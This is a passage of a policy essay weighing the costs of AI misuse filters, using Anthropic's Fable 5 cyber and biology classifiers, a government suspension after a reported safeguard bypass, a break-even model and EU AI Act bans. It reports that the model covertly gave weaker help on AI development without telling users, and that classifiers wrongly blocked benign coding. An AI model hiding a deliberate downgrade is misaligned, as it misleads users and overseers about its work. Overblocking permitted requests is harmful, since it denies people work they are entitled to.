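| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, phishing that delivers malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other public models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
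| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic excluded fraud and scams from these classifiers unless they involve malware or another cyber element. A phishing email with a malicious attachment is a prohibited use, but a false invoice that asks for a bank transfer is out of scope. The company says separate classifiers block some out-of-scope topics and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say how it treats fraud. Fable 5's cyber classifiers therefore restricted coding mainly to prevent serious attacks on computers. Their drawbacks are evidence of what happens when a developer guards against severe misuse of an everyday ability, but they don't show what drawbacks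 a scam filter would have for people who write.

### Wrongly blocked requests

Security researchers began to complain on launch day. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a research team at IBM, as saying that the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. A third researcher, quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, had the same trouble when asking for a code review.

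Under the categories Anthropic later published, these complaints describe two kinds of block. Secure coding is on the benign list, so blocking it was a mistake. A code review may involve looking for security flaws, which is often low-risk dual use, and Anthropic blocked much of that on purpose. The programmer sees the same notice either way, but the difference matters to anyone trying to reduce the blocks. Better training can fix the mistakes, while the deliberate blocks will continue until the company accepts more risk.

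Some people thought strict limits were reasonable at launch. A member of an AI cybersecurity startup said it was "better to catch more people than not enough" and then relax the limits later. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the release exciting but said the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

These are all individual reports, mostly from people in the field the classifiers were built to monitor. They confirm Anthropic's admission that the safeguards caught harmless requests, but they don't show how often the safeguards affected ordinary programmers.

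Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, and that the realistic alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Compared with a delay, the broad filter left hardly anyone worse off at first. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, which is what they would have used during a delay, and a programmer writing accounting software got the new model sooner. But this defence covers only the weeks or months needed to build the better classifier, after which biologists are losing access that the company could have given them.

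### Weaker answers

When safeguards divert a task to an older model, the loss in performance depends on how much worse that model is at the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. Because the diverted tasks were different from the ones Fable 5 answered itself, the gap of about 5 points doesn't show exactly how much diversion lowered the pass rate.

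Fable 5's overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. That is at least three times the share of sessions that Anthropic reported as diverted. Demanding technical work probably involves the restricted subjects more often than ordinary use does.

A cleaner comparison became possible in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again a single model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Fable 5.1 most likely scored lower because its stricter safeguards sent some tasks to Opus 4.8. If so, users lost about one in twelve of the tasks that the model could otherwise have completed. People whose programming involves less security work than the test does would lose less.

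The safeguards sometimes left users with nothing useful. In Anthropic's tests on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which they intervened.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that at launch the model also deliberately gave weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers were furious, and within a day the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

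A hidden downgrade can do more damage than a visible one of the same size, because users who don't know about it may build on a poor answer instead of taking the question to another model. A hidden downgrade would also be missing from any count of refusals, because the model appears to have answered.

### The 18 days without access

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The next afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline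 for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

The government has only partly explained its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The firm considers it unprecedented to apply such grounds to every foreign person in the world.

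Outside the order, officials told Anthropic that the bypass exposed dangerous hacking abilities, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that the company had refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing an unnamed source, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised that suspicion in their talks about the order.

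The two sides also disagree about how much warning the company had. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave no sign of its concern before that Friday and then set a 90-minute deadline.

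Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could produce the same results as the bypass. If that is right, the suspension prevented little harm from this bypass, because an attacker could have used one of those models instead. The government might still have feared that someone would soon find a more serious bypass.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised a protest letter by security experts, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. Roughly 100 people had signed it by June 15, according to Stan (2026) in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, and nearly 150 a day later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories asked the government to lift the order and to base any future rules on scientific tests, with time for companies to fix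 problems. They argued that taking the best models away from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly. They also mocked Anthropic's own safeguards as so aggressive that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

The signatories weakened their case by adding that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If other models are nearly as good, a ban prevents little harm, but defenders also lose little by switching. A ban could prevent little harm and still hurt defenders only if the bypass exposed ordinary abilities while Mythos 5, with its looser safeguards, gave approved defenders better ones.

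There is some evidence that the limits hurt cyber defence. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with the earlier Mythos Preview, and 22 security-sensitive bugs in a previous version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not explain the whole difference. But members of the public could not have used Fable 5 in this way, because its classifiers sent such work to Opus 4.8. The limits therefore hurt cyber defence mainly at the organisations that had Mythos 5, and on June 26 the government let some American ones use it again.

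Most people who lost Fable 5 probably lost help with ordinary programming and office work. Those who stayed with Anthropic could still use Opus 4.8, the model that had already been answering blocked requests. Before the suspension, fewer than one session in 20 had involved such a fallback. During it, every session had to run on Opus 4.8 or another older model. Assuming steady use, the 18-day suspension therefore affected at least as many sessions as 360 days of fallbacks at the launch rate. This comparison understates the difference, because a fallback may change only one answer in a long session.

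The loss in each session may have been modest. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 completed about 70% as many tasks as Fable 5, while GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Fable 5, so a customer who could easily switch to OpenAI might have lost almost nothing. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few people depended on it. A similar order against a model that companies had built into their products for a year would do far more damage.

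### The return and later changes

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

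Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier that stopped the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The company admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. Debugging is on Anthropic's own list of benign uses, so programmers with no connection to security were now having harmless requests flagged to prevent a bypass that, by the company's account, had exposed nothing unusual. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and predicted in June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

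Anthropic relaxed its biology safeguards first. On August 7 it announced that a new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. With advice from experts, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained it. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The change helped many patients and students, but not the specialists who may have had the most to gain from the stronger model.

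The limits on coding took longer to ease. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of this drop came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, as Opus 5 already could. Requests for penetration testing or exploit code still went to Opus models. The announcement also describes the 60% as a fall in false positives, but the two figures could differ because some interventions correctly stop attackers.

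Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at hacking than Fable 5. The company still expected fewer mistakes than at Fable 5's launch, but more blocks than with Opus 5. More precise classifiers can therefore reduce the burden on users, but a more capable model can increase it again.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. It blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). This figure probably doesn't measure the same thing as September's, which counts cyber interventions per Claude Code session. If it did, 100 blocks under the summer safeguards would have fallen to 40 and then to 18. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public model kept strong safeguards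 for cybersecurity and biology, and that organisations needing more access could apply through expanded verification programmes.

### The harm averted and the money lost

Nobody has published an estimate of the harm these limits prevented. Before launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing they found no method that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour. This suggests the classifiers would hinder a real attacker, but it doesn't show how many attackers tried to use Fable 5, how many gave up, or how many got what they wanted from another model. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate how much harm Anthropic prevented for each harmless request it blocked.

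The amount of money lost is just as uncertain. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order that led to the suspension. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks. It said this carried "real costs for us with customers" but gave no amount.

Even Anthropic's sales figures would be a poor guide to the effect of the restrictions, because the company was limiting Fable 5 for other reasons too. It expected more demand than it could meet, and had planned from the start to remove the model from its subscription plans on June 23 and charge for it separately. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and then had to pay extra. A fall in use that summer could have come from the suspension, the stricter classifier or the price.

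## Whether the difference in cost justifies different instruments

Nobody can say how much harm Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 prevented for each harmless request they blocked. But we can work out how much harm a filter would have to prevent to be worthwhile. If filters for everyday misuse meet that threshold as easily as filters for catastrophic misuse do, the difference in cost doesn't justify separate instruments.

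### A break-even test

The test uses five quantities:

- m is the base rate of misuse, the share of requests that are malicious.
- h is the harm from each misuse, in dollars.
- a is the share of that harm a filter really averts, after counting offenders who get the same help elsewhere.
- f is the false-positive rate.
- b is what a legitimate user loses from one wrongful refusal.

For the average request, a filter averts m × a × h of harm and costs legitimate users (1 − m) × f × b. Gating pays when:

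m × a × h > (1 − m) × f × b

This is Anderljung and Hazell's tradeoff rearranged, with the effect of substitutes written into a.

The earlier filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Suppose, as before, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that each wrongful refusal costs $5. If four out of five refused offenders get help from another model, the fraction of misuses the filter prevents, a, is 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19. In a million requests, the filter wrongly refuses about 10,000 legitimate ones, which costs users $50,000, and prevents 19 misuses. It breaks even if each misuse would do about $2,630 of harm.

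The filter costs $50,000 per million requests. It averts only $9,500 of harm per million requests if each scam takes $500, but $95,000 if each takes $5,000, which is more than the filter costs. If one request in 100 million leads to a catastrophe costing $10 billion, the filter averts an average of $19 million of harm per million requests, 380 times its cost.

Restrictions aimed at preventing catastrophes easily pass the break-even test, while those aimed at preventing scams may or may not, which broadly fits the case for separate instruments. But the break-even point changes a lot when the other assumptions change.

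| Assumption changed | Harm per misuse at which the filter breaks even |
| --- | --- |
| None | $2,630 |
| The filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of legitimate requests | $132 |
| No offender can get help elsewhere | $526 |
| Only one refused offender in 20 gives up | $10,500 |
| One request in 1,000 is malicious | $263 |
| A wrongful refusal costs $1 | $526 |

Severity alone doesn't determine whether a developer should restrict an ability. With the more precise filter, even the $500 scam passes the test. But if a terrorist can get equally good help from an unprotected model, *a* is zero and the filter prevents nothing, however terrible the attack would be. The $10 billion catastrophe would also fail the test if only one request in 40 billion led to it.

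### Putting real losses into the test

The available figures for harm per scam fall on both sides of $2,630. Quartz (2026) reports that about four in five people who complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about an impostor scam in 2025 had lost nothing, and that the median loss among the rest was $700. The FBI's average is far higher, at about $40,000 per complaint. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in AI-related losses.

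Neither figure is the harm per malicious request, because a scammer may send one AI-written message to thousands of people or need a hundred requests to deceive one person. But we don't need to know that harm to calculate m × h, which is the total harm from misuse divided by the total number of requests.

As an illustration, if Americans make 100 billion writing requests to AI models a year, the $893 million comes to about 0.9 cents per request. The filter averts 19% of that, or 0.17 cents, and costs legitimate users 5 cents, so its cost is about 30 times its benefit.

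But reported losses leave out most fraud. The FTC estimates that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That is about 16 times the amount people reported to the agency that year. If AI-related losses are understated by the same factor, the filter prevents nearly 3 cents in losses per request. That is still less than the filter costs, but a filter with half as many false positives would roughly break even.

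This calculation overstates the filter's benefit, because it includes scams that used cloned voices or fake videos and scams that would have succeeded without AI. A broad filter on writing therefore seems to do more harm than good at a 1% error rate, but the margin is too small to rule out a much more precise filter.

The test has two limits. It counts a dollar lost by a pensioner the same as a dollar lost by a company. It also compares a filter only with doing nothing, so a filter that passes may still be worse than catching offenders afterwards.

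### Shavell's four factors

Societies can manage a risky activity by setting safety rules in advance or by making people pay for any harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine which works better. He was writing about accidents, but the factors also apply to developers, who can make misuse of their models harder even though they don't intend it.

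The choice of instrument depends partly on who understands the risks. If private parties understand them better than an authority does, there is a case for leaving the decision to them and holding them responsible. With scams, only the scammer knows that an invoice is false, so rules applied before the message is sent will often restrict people who aren't scammers. With pathogens, governments and specialist laboratories may know more about the danger than a student who asks about them.

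Another consideration is whether the responsible party could pay for the harm. A large developer could easily compensate someone who lost $5,000, but no company could pay for a pandemic that cost trillions. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that in court, so it has the same financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster as a $100 billion one.

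A party may also never face a lawsuit, which is a common problem with everyday misuse. A scam victim in Ohio usually can't identify a gang in Cambodia, let alone sue it, and rarely learns which model wrote the messages, so the gang and the model's developer can both expect to pay nothing. Investigators would put far more effort into finding whoever caused a catastrophe, but the threat of punishment does little to deter someone who is willing to die.

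The last factor is administrative cost. Rules set in advance apply to everyone, while courts deal only with cases where someone claims harm. If 9,999 requests in 10,000 are honest, checking them all is wasteful, but checking requests in a narrow scientific field costs little compared with a pandemic.

For catastrophes, all four factors favour acting in advance, at least in fields as specialised as pathogen research. For scams, knowledge and administrative cost favour acting afterwards, but the small chance of a lawsuit does not. Ability to pay is mixed, since the developer has money but the gang's is usually out of reach.

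*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) adds that using regulation and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators don't know enough about each risk to set ideal rules, and liability deters too little when injurers can't pay or aren't sued. Each method partly makes up for the other's weakness. This is a reason to expect some safeguards in advance even for everyday misuse, and some punishment afterwards even for attempts at a catastrophe.

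### How well enforcement works afterwards

Supporters of separate instruments assume that others can correct everyday harm after it happens, by compensating the victim or preventing a repeat.

Fraud victims rarely get compensation. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2025. The FTC says its work against deceptive and unfair business practices led to more than $1.8 billion in redress, which would cover about a ninth of those losses even if all of it had gone to that year's fraud victims. Compensation also depends on how the victim paid. The Spokesman-Review reports that credit cards were the most common payment method in fraud reports, but that people lost the most money through bank payments, which the US rule on disputed card charges doesn't cover.

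Some criminals specialise in defrauding scam victims who are trying to get their money back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to pose as law firms and as the FBI's complaint centre. The network offered to recover victims' losses, then charged them a fee.

The argument therefore rests mainly on preventing the next harm, and the best public evidence comes from developers' reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a studio in China ran a network of more than 20 dating apps. It promised users human company, but about three-quarters of the profiles belonged to AI characters powered by Claude. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged about 2.4 million messages with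 at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep talking.

The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges, so a filter that read messages one at a time would have had almost nothing to detect. Investigators could see the whole operation, including the linked accounts, the volume of messages and the hidden payment system. Anthropic banned the accounts, passed information to Apple and Google, and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

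This case supports enforcement over filters, but the apps had reached tens of thousands of people by the time Anthropic acted. Anthropic doesn't say how long the apps had been running, how much users had paid or whether anyone got a refund.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) has similar gaps. The scammers' messages suggested they had dealt with hundreds of targets and taken thousands of dollars from some of them, but OpenAI couldn't verify this and doesn't know the total losses. OpenAI began its investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, which shows how companies whose services are used later in a scam can help.

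Journalists found much larger numbers. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme FRONTLINE, drew on tens of thousands of leaked files from scam centres. One trafficked worker had targeted about 50,000 people in a month, using software built on American AI models. Criminals who bought such software, most of it based on ChatGPT and Gemini, took in tens of millions of dollars. The developers' reports may therefore show only a small part of the problem. Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable it found and "aren't typical misuse".

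### What a ban prevents

A banned offender may come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers, including virologists, covert access to American models, but the operator was back within days. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a Russian influence operation.

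The value of a ban depends on how quickly the developer finds the offender and how long the offender stays away. If a gang works for 30 days before each ban and needs five days to return, bans prevent five days of fraud in every 35, or about 14%. If the developer catches the gang after five days, bans prevent half the fraud. These are upper limits, because the gang may use another model while it is locked out. Still, 14% isn't far below the 19% that the filter prevented, and bans don't require refusing 10,000 honest requests in every million.

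Developers publish none of the figures needed to do this calculation properly: the typical time from first misuse to ban, the share of offenders who return, the share who are never caught, and the number of honest users who lose their accounts by mistake. A wrongful ban can do far more damage than a wrongful refusal, so enforcement may burden legitimate users more than its supporters assume.

Refusing a request doesn't reliably stop the offender. After ChatGPT refused to help plan a Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, the same user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Anthropic saw researchers at the Chinese AI company Zhipu give up on Fable's cyber abilities and switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. Two cases are too few to estimate what share of offenders switch,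 but they show that a developer can't count every refusal as a prevented harm.

Enforcement has another weakness with code, because a program keeps working after its author loses access to the model that helped write it. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account but acknowledged that this didn't affect the finished system, which runs on the service's own computers with local models. A ban can interrupt an email scam, though, because the scam needs new messages every day.

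Developers can often find the people behind an influence operation but can't undo what readers have come to believe. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that one elaborate campaign seemed to have reached few people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that about six weeks later, OpenAI rated another Russian operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, not propaganda. A filter on persuasive writing would have missed most of this activity, but the reports helped investigators understand the operation.

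### An everyday misuse that the EU gates in advance

The European Union has decided to stop one common misuse before it happens. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has banned "nudification" systems, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records three new provisions in Article 5, which lists prohibited practices. Companies may not sell systems made to produce this material in the EU, or other systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban also covers those who deploy AI systems to produce such material.

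The harm from these apps is far below any developer's definition of a catastrophe. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, one of the members responsible for the law, justified the ban by the harm the apps do to their victims, who are real people and overwhelmingly women. If developers restricted capabilities strictly according to severity, they would let people make the images and punish them afterwards.

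Gating is better here under the break-even test because nearly everyone who uses a nudification app wants to misuse it, so m is close to 1 and there are few honest users to refuse. If nine in ten requests are abusive and each honest user loses $5, a total ban is worthwhile when each abusive image does at least about $3 of harm, even if only one offender in five gives up. The actual harm to the person pictured is surely much greater. Correction afterwards also works poorly, because nobody can reliably recall an image that has spread through a school.

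General image models are a harder case. Many people use them to edit photographs, so a developer can't withdraw the ability altogether. But it can check the finished image for nudity, which is much easier than checking an invoice for fraud. Some artists and photographers with consenting models will lose useful help, but people retouching holiday pictures won't notice a difference. The ban is days old, so there is no evidence yet of how much abuse it prevents or how many legitimate images it blocks.

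### The EU's rule on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related rule protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

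The EU's ban also covers this everyday misuse, because "significant" harm can fall well short of a catastrophe. The ban applies to a practice rather than an ability, so a model that writes persuasively is legal, as is an advertisement that makes someone want a car. To find a violation, a regulator has to examine the technique, its effect on people's decisions and the resulting harm, and much of that evidence exists only after somebody has used the system.

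A dating app operating in the EU could plausibly break this rule if its AI characters pretended to be human so that lonely people would keep paying. Like a lawsuit, the rule would do little to stop a studio that hides its ownership and works from abroad. It is more likely to influence companies with a reputation and assets to protect.

The two rules treat misuses of similar severity differently for good reasons. A developer can recognise a sexual image when the model creates it, but usually can't recognise manipulation from the text. Honest users also lose little if the developer blocks sexual images, but a lot if it blocks persuasive text.

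### Coding and serious cyberattacks

Coding is the hardest ability to classify because it changes by degrees. A model that can repair a program can usually find some of its flaws. A better model can write code to exploit those flaws, and an even better one can run an attack across a whole network.

Criminals already use capabilities in the middle of this range. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools.

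Some of the attacks were serious. Anthropic reports that hackers probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login credentials belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, they stole hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records from a technology company. A lone activist and a Russian espionage group also ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thinks these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

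These attacks used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which millions of people rely on for ordinary programming. None used Fable or Mythos, the models with Anthropic's strictest cyber safeguards. The case suggests that Anthropic's limits on its best model either deterred these attackers from trying it or led them to use weaker models, and that the weaker models were good enough for the attacks.

A strict split handles such attacks badly. They are too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, so they would be left to enforcement afterwards. But a stolen national identity number is harder to replace than a stolen bank card. One breach also went from first access to mass data theft in hours, which leaves almost no time to find and close an account. The Russian group had AI agents test its malware against security software and rebuild it until it went undetected, so lessons from one attack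 were less useful against the next.

Cyberattacks justify restricting the most dangerous steps, such as attacking a live system, before a model can cause a catastrophe, but not a broad filter on code. Verified access can exempt security professionals.

### Graduated safeguards or a strict split

A developer could replace the strict split with graduated safeguards, which are tighter where the harm is greater, misuse is easier to recognise and substitutes are scarcer. For ordinary writing, it might only keep records. It might require identification from accounts that send messages in bulk, allow exploit code only for verified professionals, and block help with pathogens for nearly everyone.

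Whether restricting a misuse passes the break-even test can depend on the safeguard. The check on bulk senders requires them to prove that their business exists. If one high-volume account in 100 belongs to a gang, the proof costs each honest customer $10 in staff time, and the check averts 19% of the gangs' harm, then it breaks even when each gang account would otherwise do about $5,200 of damage. An account that sends thousands of fraudulent messages a day could easily do that much, so this check probably passes the test, even though a filter on all writing fails.

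A strict split is easier for outsiders to check, while many levels give a company more room to interpret its rules in its own favour. A developer could also extend graduated safeguards a little after every scandal, until its model gave slightly worse help with all writing.

Developers could reduce both risks by keeping firm thresholds for catastrophes and publishing three things before adding any safeguard below them: its false-positive rate on the requests it affects, an estimate of how many offenders would go elsewhere, and a date for removing it if the benefits don't appear. Only the false-positive rate is easy to measure in advance. But a company that can't give even a rough range for the other figures has little basis for believing that restricting everyday writing or coding does more good than harm.

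The difference in cost therefore justifies different instruments for a pathogen and a phishing email, but it doesn't justify a rule that developers should never restrict an ability to prevent everyday misuse. Banning nudification apps takes so little from legitimate users that a ban is justified even though each harm is small in scale. A filter on persuasive writing would burden legitimate users heavily because it can't tell most scams from honest letters. Even if a developer solved that problem, scammers could still use other models.
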